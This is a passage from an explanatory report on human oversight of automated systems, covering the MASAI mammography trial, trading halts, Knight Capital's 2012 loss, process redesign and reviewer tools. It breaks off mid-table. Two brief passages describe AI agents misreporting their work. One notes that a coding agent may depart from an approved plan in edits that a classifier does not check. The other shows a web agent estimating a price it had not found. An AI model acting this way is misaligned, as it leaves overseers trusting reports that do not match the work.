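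Not everyone worked this way all the time. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone can check thoroughly, not as laziness. They did not measure how many errors developers missed by taking them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Longer tasks might also call for closer supervision.

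Trusting the plan matters more now that approving a plan can also switch on auto mode. The classifier looks for dangerous actions and doesn't check most edits inside the project. If the agent departs from the plan in those edits, the user will find out only by reading the code or seeing the program fail.

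## Breast cancer screening with AI sorting the scans

In a large Swedish screening trial, a radiologist still read every scan, and software decided only which scans also needed a second radiologist. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, took most approvals away from people. The catch rate is easier to measure in screening than in the other cases, because many of the cancers that radiologists miss come to light within a couple of years and a registry records them. Researchers can count these misses without planting errors.

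### Two radiologists for every scan

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and a screening examination normally consists of two of each breast. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every set. Either can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so the two opinions are not fully independent.

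In double reading, the second radiologist reads about 2,270 scans for each additional cancer found. This figure is calculated from a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and the workload will probably grow. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that guidelines now recommend screening for more age groups.

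Two radiologists reading the same mammogram can still miss a cancer. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled examination. According to research that Lång and colleagues cite, 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

### How the Swedish trial sorted scans

The trial, called MASAI, ran within the national screening programme at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

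In the AI-supported group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This method sorts scans by risk, which differs slightly from referring the most uncertain cases to a person. When the software failed to produce a score, which happened in 0.7% of examinations, two radiologists read the scan, as before.

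Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the images without the marks first. They were also told to recall every woman whose scan was in roughly the top 1% of risk, unless the alarm was obviously false. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. This kept the better readers from ending up in one group, but all the radiologists knew which group they were reading.

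The table shows the AI-supported group in the trial's first analysis, which covered about 80,000 women across both groups. It leaves out 306 scans without a score, in which radiologists found no cancers.

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | about 5,080 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 212 |
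| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of scans with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found, and the 490 scans in the top-risk group alone contained more than half.

### Where the 44% saving comes from

If two radiologists read a share p of the scans and one reads the rest, each scan needs 1 + p readings on average instead of two. The saving is therefore

(2 − (1 + p)) / 2 = (1 − p) / 2

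*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.2% fewer readings in the full trial, which implies that p, the share of scans read twice, was about 11.6%. But only 7.2% of scans had a score of 10.

Consensus meetings explain most of the gap, because the trial counted those readings too. The 53,043 women in the AI-supported group needed one reading each. Second readings added 3,800 for scans with a score of 10 and 368 for scans without a score. If each of the 2,023 consensus meetings counts as two readings, the total is 61,257, nine more than the published figure of 61,248. Without counting the meetings, the saving would have been about 46%. Radiologists referred nearly the same share of cases to a meeting in both groups (3.8% and 3.7%), so routing did not reduce the work of consensus meetings.

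Nobody measured how long the readings took. Lång and colleagues assumed 50 an hour, or 72 seconds each, and calculated that the first analysis alone had saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work. Seventy-two seconds is short, but the radiologist has the images on the screen, whereas Cigna's medical directors reportedly had only codes and coverage rules.

### More cancers found

The next table gives the results for all participants. The last three rows, published after two years of follow-up, come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

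| Measure | What it means | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | All examinations of a scan by a radiologist | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | Women recalled who turned out not to have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | Cancers diagnosed after a clear result, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
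| Sensitivity | Share of all known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The safety standard in the first analysis was low. The programme normally found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3. AI-supported screening found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This ruled out a collapse in detection, but not a moderate increase in missed cancers.

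In the full trial, radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Finding more cancers can do harm through overdiagnosis, in which women are treated for cancers that would never have caused trouble. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into surrounding tissue, and most of the increase was in small tumours. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they started. Each group had three low-grade cancers in the milk ducts, the kind most likely to stay harmless. Nine of the additional cancers were intermediate grade, and Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that some of these could be overdiagnosis.

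Sensitivity is the catch rate of the whole process, and it follows from the counts. Doctors later diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group, so the two rates are

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Randomisation should give both groups about the same number of cancers. If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to about 17, but they fell only to 82. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have surfaced later than that or not at all, though chance may account for some of the difference. Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would have been 78.4%, because radiologists found more cancers at screening. The next screening round should help to separate earlier detection from overdiagnosis, since earlier detection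 should leave fewer cancers to find.

### What the non-inferiority result shows

MASAI mainly tested whether women would have more interval cancers if most scans had only one reader. It was a non-inferiority trial, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women based on the standard group's rate.

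The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The new method passed because the whole range lies below 1.20. But the range also includes 1.00, so the trial didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did find 11 fewer, but a difference that small could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the 12% reduction as non-significant. The result still strongly supports the redesign, which was meant to save work without missing many more cancers. Statistics can't settle whether an increase of up to 20% would have been acceptable, which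 is a matter of judgement.

The trial also can't show which part of the redesign helped, because it reduced the number of readers, gave radiologists the risk score and showed them marks all at once. The meta-analysis suggests that removing a second reader would by itself lower detection slightly, so the scores and marks presumably more than made up for the loss. Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to a single reader found only 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that the software or the way radiologists used it might explain MASAI's larger gain. An organisation that copied the routing rule but left out the marks could not expect the same result.

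### Why a person still read every scan

Lång and colleagues give two main reasons for leaving the final decision on recalls to radiologists. Doing so keeps false positives down and meets existing medical and legal requirements, whereas the legal position of software that decides alone is uncertain.

The evidence on false positives is convincing for high-scoring scans. In the full trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top-risk group, even though they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the first analysis, they cleared 2,459 of the 2,875 scans with a score of 10. Automatic recall would have sent thousands of healthy women for further tests.

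That argument doesn't apply to scans with low scores, where the question is whether anyone needs to look at all. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 readings an hour, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer found. According to the meta-analysis, the second radiologist in ordinary double reading finds an additional cancer about every 45 hours. Reading the low-score scans also led to 253 recalls of women in whom doctors found no cancer.

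Still, a person can respond to information the software doesn't have. Women sometimes report a lump at screening, and the programme recalls them if the mammogram can't safely rule out cancer. Such symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls of women with scores of 1 to 9.

Routing also changes what radiologists expect to find. In the hospital study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. MASAI's designers tried to use this effect, expecting that radiologists who knew the score would be quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. But a radiologist who expects nothing in a low-score scan may also be less likely to notice a cancer that the software missed, and catching those cancers is the main reason for having a person look.

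### Scans that no person reads

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the next step, in which people don't read the low-scoring scans. According to its registration entry in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, people would read only scans with scores above 7. The trial also used Transpara and included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

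Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the examinations under this strategy, which cut their workload by 63.6%. The detection rate rose about 15%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. In AITIC, the software also helped radiologists with the scans they still read. If that help is good enough, screening can find more cancers with fewer readings.

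But recalls also rose by about 15%, and on this measure the strategy failed its non-inferiority test. The increase came from ordinary mammography, where the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women. That is roughly eight extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image, both rates stayed about the same.

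Every examination in AITIC also had standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone, as ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) explains. Running both methods on the same scans is a sensible way to test the change, because double reading protects participants and can reveal cancers in scans that the software would have excluded. A programme that stopped reading those scans would lose both benefits. Unless radiologists kept reading a sample, it would learn of a missed cancer only when the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next examination.

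Very different rules can produce the same saving. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom in which software cleared scans with scores up to 3, about half of the total, and two radiologists read nearly all the others. This averages about one reading per scan, close to MASAI's figure before consensus meetings, but MASAI gave almost every scan one human reader. If the software sometimes gives a visible cancer a very low score, only MASAI's rule leaves a person who might see it. If single readers often miss cancers in the middle of the scale, the simulated rule has the advantage of a second reader.

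### Whether radiologists follow wrong marks

In the *Radiology* experiment that the EDPS cites, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated about 82% and 46% correctly. Although a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer and the experiment was not routine screening, the effect is large.

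Older marking software also did badly in practice. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which clinics found no more invasive cancers after introducing it, and 34% more in situ cancers, an increase that was not statistically significant. Other studies linked the software to more false positives and higher costs, and its use in screening could not be justified.

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in MASAI because the false positive rate did not rise. The radiologists also dismissed most of the software's strongest warnings. Both observations concern errors of commission, such as recalling a healthy woman because the software wrongly marked her scan. They don't show whether radiologists made errors of omission by overlooking visible cancers in scans the software had scored as low risk.

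The interval cancer result makes a large overall increase in such omissions unlikely. A small increase is still possible, because the additional cancers that the marks helped radiologists find could have offset it. MASAI did not include a direct test, which would place scans with known cancers and wrongly low scores among a radiologist's ordinary work, like the mammograms that Evans and colleagues added. Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may deserve a closer look. Radiologists found 31 of them with AI support and 40 without it. The difference may be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not support the idea that the software underrates these cancers.

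Some programmes reduce the risk of bias by hiding the software's result until people have decided. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on GEMINI, a British study with a similar design. If the radiologists cleared a woman whom the software flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her scan with the suspicious areas marked. These designs keep the two readers' opinions independent of the software, but because they still use both readers, the software adds work instead of saving it. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could make radiologists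 rely too heavily on AI over time.

### Limits and adoption

MASAI was a large randomised trial funded by public bodies and a cancer charity, so its evidence is stronger than Anthropic's test of its own classifier. But it took place in one Swedish region, and all the radiologists worked at a single reading centre. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. A programme with many junior radiologists might get worse results. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards, about 2% in this trial.

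The trial tested one version of one product with one make of mammography machine. ScreenPoint had set up the scores so that about a tenth of scans would get each one, but in the first analysis 21% scored 1 and only 7.2% scored 10. Such shifts don't matter much for MASAI's workload, which would still have fallen by over 42% before consensus meetings if 15% of scans had scored 10. They matter more when the threshold determines which scans nobody reads. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who ran Google's system on live cases at 12 British sites found a similar shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

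A new version of the AI can also score scans differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a later one. Of the cancers that screening had found, the later version scored 93.5% as a 10, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update therefore mainly raised scores for cancers that radiologists were already finding.

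Researchers do not yet know whether detecting more cancers leads to fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds, or whether the time saved is worth the price of the software. Hernström and colleagues said in 2025 that economic analyses were under way.

Swedish health authorities have begun adopting AI-supported screening before those answers are available. In early 2026 Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that many Swedish regions had started to introduce it and that other parts of Europe were starting too. She said starting was fairly easy because it mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. Lund University, which published her remarks, did not specify how many regions had adopted the software, or whether they had also adopted MASAI's rule for deciding which scans only one radiologist reads.

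## Trading limits and halts in stock markets

In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still looked at every scan. In electronic trading, software sends and fills orders in thousandths of a second, so nobody can approve each one. Instead, people set limits before trading starts, and automatic stops give them time to act when something goes wrong. A crash in 2010 and one broker's loss in 2012 show why both are necessary.

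### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes how a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

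The investor left the selling to a program whose only instruction was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyer has appeared. The program finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which people entered some of the orders by hand, had taken the investor more than five hours.

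At 2:45:28 p.m., exchange software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds after its price had dropped 12.75 points (just over 1%) in about half a second. The price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, according to testimony from CME Group, which runs the exchange. The pause was meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

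A five-second pause is too short for a person to find out what is happening. The pause mainly gave other programs time to offer to buy, so people exercised their judgement beforehand, when they designed it. The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those seconds. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this was a single event, and buyers might have returned without it. CME still uses a similar control called Velocity Logic, according to Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025).

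Individual stocks had no coordinated pause. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and people at each firm had to decide whether to continue. With so many buyers and sellers gone, some orders were filled at prices that nobody had expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but a sale at 55% below the earlier price still stood.

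The investor's program may not fully explain the crash. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

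In late July, Knight installed new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The missed server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and had not tested Power Peg again.

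The first warnings came almost an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, the missed server turned 212 customer orders into millions of new ones. Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the open, but their monitoring tool didn't show limits or alerts, and it lagged when volume was high. The account holding the positions also held other trades, so staff could not quickly identify the source. They tried to find the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those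 servers started running Power Peg too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute the orders ran. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight's staff were on the loop and saw the problem almost immediately, but they lost time trying to diagnose it. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing, but Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that. No software enforced the account's $2 million limit. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted almost at once. A second technician could also have compared the eight servers days earlier, without time pressure.

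### Limits that apply before an order leaves

A rule against this kind of failure already existed. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) sets out Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and which began to apply in July 2011. Brokers that send orders directly to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders above credit or capital limits, which each broker sets in advance. The controls must also reject apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an implausible price or size.

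In simplified form, a capital limit lets an order through only if

E + U + N ≤ L

where E is the firm's current exposure, U is the value of its unfilled orders, N is the new order and L is the limit. Suppose a firm with a $10 million limit holds $7 million of shares and has $2 million of orders waiting. It must refuse another $2 million order, because the total would reach $11 million. A control that ignored the waiting orders would count only $9 million and let it through. Knight's position limits had this gap.

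Some limits still send orders to a person. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes two kinds of block in the *Market Access Rule* chapter of its 2026 oversight report. Hard blocks stop an order, while soft blocks hold it until someone reviews and releases it. FINRA recommends that staff follow written steps and record why they released an order, and that a supervisor check those reasons separately. This routing keeps a person in the loop for a small share of orders. If most soft blocks are false alarms, staff may start releasing orders as automatically as developers approved Claude Code's prompts. FINRA gives no figures on how many bad orders staff release.

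It reports that some firms set limits too high for their business, and that others raise limits during the day without approval or fail to lower them afterwards. A limit offers little protection if staff can raise it whenever it gets in the way.

Knight had also reviewed its controls. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department and other staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices, and it fixed that particular problem. The following March, its chief executive signed the annual certification without noticing that it failed to say the controls complied with the rule. Much of this review was nominal, even though the people involved had months instead of seconds.

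### Price bands and pauses for single stocks

Two weeks after the 2010 crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro told the Senate that, as a first remedy, trading in a stock would pause for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (Schapiro, 2010). In 2013, the exchanges began replacing these pauses with Limit Up-Limit Down, which also prevents trades at extreme prices before a pause begins. The exchanges and FINRA wrote the rules, and the SEC approved them.

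The system calculates a reference price R, normally the average over the previous five minutes, and allows trades only between

R × (1 − p) and R × (1 + p)

For most large companies' shares, the price bands are 5% below and above the reference price. If that price is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. When the lowest offer to sell stays at the lower band for 15 seconds, or the highest bid stays at the upper band, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes. Traders can use the time to look for news, check whether their own software caused the move and change their orders. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

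Pauses in single stocks can make others harder to price. On 24 August 2015, SEC (2015) staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to price funds when some of those shares weren't trading. E-mini futures had also paused at their 5% limit for the five minutes before the stock market opened. The largest fund that follows the S&P 500 was still down 5.2% at the open and 7.8% by 9:35, so the pause did not have the effect that many people attribute to the one in 2010.

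### Market-wide halts in March 2020

Exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The current rules compare the S&P 500 with its closing value the day before. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading in all US stocks and stock options for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The exchanges and FINRA set these levels with the SEC's approval.

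The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The table follows the timeline in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | After trading resumed | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | −9.5% |
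| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then recovered | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The index never reached the 13% level, but it closed below the first threshold on three of the four days. The halts could still have served their purpose, which is to give people time to reconsider prices, because shares may really have been worth less. But the group consisted of exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from trading and investment firms, so it was judging its members' own rules. Nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

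The halts did expose a mismatch between the limits on stocks and futures. According to Sidley Austin's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), stock index futures had the same three percentage limits as stocks during the day, but a 5% limit overnight. On three of the four days, the E-mini hit that overnight limit before the stock market opened, which left traders with less information about where prices were heading. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also began reopening futures five minutes before stocks after a halt, so that traders could see a futures price first.

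The SEC made the rules for market-wide trading halts permanent in 2022. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 6% in one day, about one percentage point short of the drop that triggers a halt.

### Whether halts make people sell sooner

The main objection to halts is that traders may rush to sell before one begins, which is known as the magnet effect. Suppose selling now costs a trader 1% more than waiting, while being unable to sell during a halt would cost 10%. The trader is then better off selling now if the chance of a halt is above 10%. The sale pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers a halt, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to sell.

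China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, the market fell through both levels. It did so again on 7 January, reaching the second level about two minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rules from the next day and acknowledged a magnet effect.

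China's two halt levels were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. In the United States the gap is six points. An earlier US version had narrower gaps, and on 27 October 1997 the market hit the second level less than half an hour after reopening from the first halt. But China's market was already falling for other reasons, and it fell much further that month after the rules ended.

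Findings are mixed on the magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a limit as they near it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, finds in a theoretical model that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile near the threshold and make reaching it more likely. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices sped up towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a five-minute auction. The difference fits the trader's calculation above, because missing five minutes of trading matters much less than missing the rest of the day.

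The March 2020 halts add little evidence on this question because three of them began within six minutes of the opening, including one after one second. That left almost no time for a rush to build up during normal trading.

### When an automatic stop is safe

An automatic stop needs a danger signal that software can measure before much harm has happened. Trading has several, including prices, exposure and the number of orders, though even these can lag. On 24 August 2015 the S&P 500 never showed the 7% fall that triggers a market-wide halt, partly because the index still used Friday's prices for stocks that had not opened. A missed cancer gives no such signal on the day of the scan. Robodebt's caseload did, growing about fiftyfold. A weekly cap at twice the old rate would have stopped the system on its first morning at full speed.

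The process must also be able to stop safely. Stock markets close every night, so people are used to waiting. An aircraft cannot stop safely in mid-flight, and a missile defence system that pauses during an attack may let a missile through. Even in stock markets, stopping prevents further trades but doesn't undo earlier ones, so Knight still had to get rid of its unwanted shares.

Finally, someone needs the authority to restart the process and a rule for when to do so. The exchanges' rules already specify this for a 15-minute halt. Where a person decides, as with a soft block or with limits set in advance for weapons, that person needs to be able to keep the process stopped despite pressure to resume. The Robodebt cap would probably have failed on this point because the government wanted the larger number of debts, which would have given whoever controlled the cap a strong reason to raise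 it.

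## Speeding up reviewers or changing the process

Suppose an insurer takes ten days to decide a claim, with eight for analysis and two for human review. If software makes the analysis instant, the claim still takes two days, so faster analysis alone can make the process at most five times as fast. If the reviewers also work twice as fast, the claim takes one day, a tenfold gain. If reviews still take two days but people review only one claim in ten and software settles the rest instantly, the average falls to 0.2 days, a fiftyfold gain.

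The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. In its usual form it is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where S is the overall gain, p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Here p is 0.8. When the analysis is instant, p / s is zero and S is 1 / 0.2, or 5.

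| Change | Analysis | Review | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 0.8 days | 2 days | 2.8 days | 3.6 times |
| Instant analysis | 0 | 2 days | 2 days | 5 times |
| Instant analysis, reviewers twice as fast | 0 | 1 day | 1 day | 10 times |
| Instant analysis, one claim in ten reviewed | 0 | 0.2 days on average | 0.2 days on average | 50 times |

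The average in the last row combines the nine in ten claims that take no time with the one in ten that still takes two days. Those slower claims may take less time if most of the two days is spent waiting. In the queue described at the start, a reviewer can examine ten items an hour and receives 9.5, so each item takes two hours on average, including the wait. Sending that reviewer only a tenth of the items would cut the average to under seven minutes.

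However, reviewers miss every error in the claims they skip. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the claims they review. They would catch 16 errors by reviewing everything, but fewer than two on average by reviewing a random tenth. In the Swedish screening trial, the 7% of scans with the highest scores contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. A rule that picked out wrong claims equally well would send 17 of the 20 errors to reviewers, who would catch about 14. The case for reviewing fewer claims therefore depends on how well the rule finds the errors.

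### Hammer's case for rebuilding first

The management consultant Michael Hammer made the best-known argument for redesigning processes in *Reengineering Work* (1990). He wrote that companies had spent heavily on computers and gained little because they used them to speed up old procedures instead of asking why those procedures existed.

His main example is the department that paid Ford's suppliers, which had more than 500 employees in North America. A clerk there compared a purchase order, a delivery record and the supplier's invoice, which had to agree on 14 items. Most of the work went into cases where they didn't. Ford planned to cut the staff by about 20% with better computer systems until it found that Mazda did the same job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was five times as large as it should have been.

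Ford changed the process by telling suppliers to stop sending invoices, rather than helping its clerks investigate mismatches faster. Under the new process, a clerk at the loading dock looks up each delivery in a database of orders and sends it back if there is no matching order. If there is one, the computer compares three items and prepares the cheque. Where Ford introduced this, the number of staff fell by 75%. A person still checks each delivery, but can now see the goods and send back an unwanted delivery before it leads to a dispute over payment.

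Hammer's insurance example shows why speeding up workers may barely shorten a process. One insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in its offices, but people worked on it for only 17 minutes. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast employees would have saved only those 17 minutes. At another insurer, Mutual Benefit Life, an application could pass through 30 steps and 19 people in five departments, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company gave the whole application to one case manager, who had software for routine judgements and could consult a doctor or senior underwriter on hard cases. The average turnaround fell to between two and five days.

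Hammer also asked why a manager has to sign a purchase request, a question that matters for any human checkpoint. The signature might be a real decision or only a control. A company could ask what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, or none. At one manufacturer, small purchases made up about 35% of orders, and processing one could cost more than the goods. The manufacturer let departments buy directly from approved suppliers with a bank card and checked the transactions against its accounts at the end of the month. Checking after the purchase is reasonable for items like pencils because a wrong order costs little. *Business Process Reengineering*, a university summary of the article, lists the related principle that the people who do the work should also make the decisions, with controls built into the process.

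Hammer had a commercial interest in this argument. According to the magazine strategy+business, such stories, collected by researchers at Index, the consulting firm he worked with, became the foundation of a new consulting business. The examples are successes, and he doesn't report how many payments were wrong or applications badly judged before and after the redesigns. He also admitted that redesign was "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result."

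### What better tools do for a reviewer

Giving reviewers better tools is less disruptive than changing the process because everyone can keep doing the same job. The AI marks in the Swedish trial probably helped radiologists find more cancers, but that trial also changed the process.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests tools for overseeing agents. It reports three studies of a web-search agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The interface, Magentic-UI, shows the agent's plan, every action it takes, summaries and screenshots.

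In the first study, participants used the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often, the agent had not found the youth ticket price and had estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with citations linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.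 The tasks differed between the three designs, which may explain some of the gap. Participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart also did badly because several of them accepted a wrong answer when the agent's process looked reasonable, much as some developers trust a coding agent's plan without reading the code.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The table's counts of errors caught and correct answers rejected are calculated from the published averages.

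| Result | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
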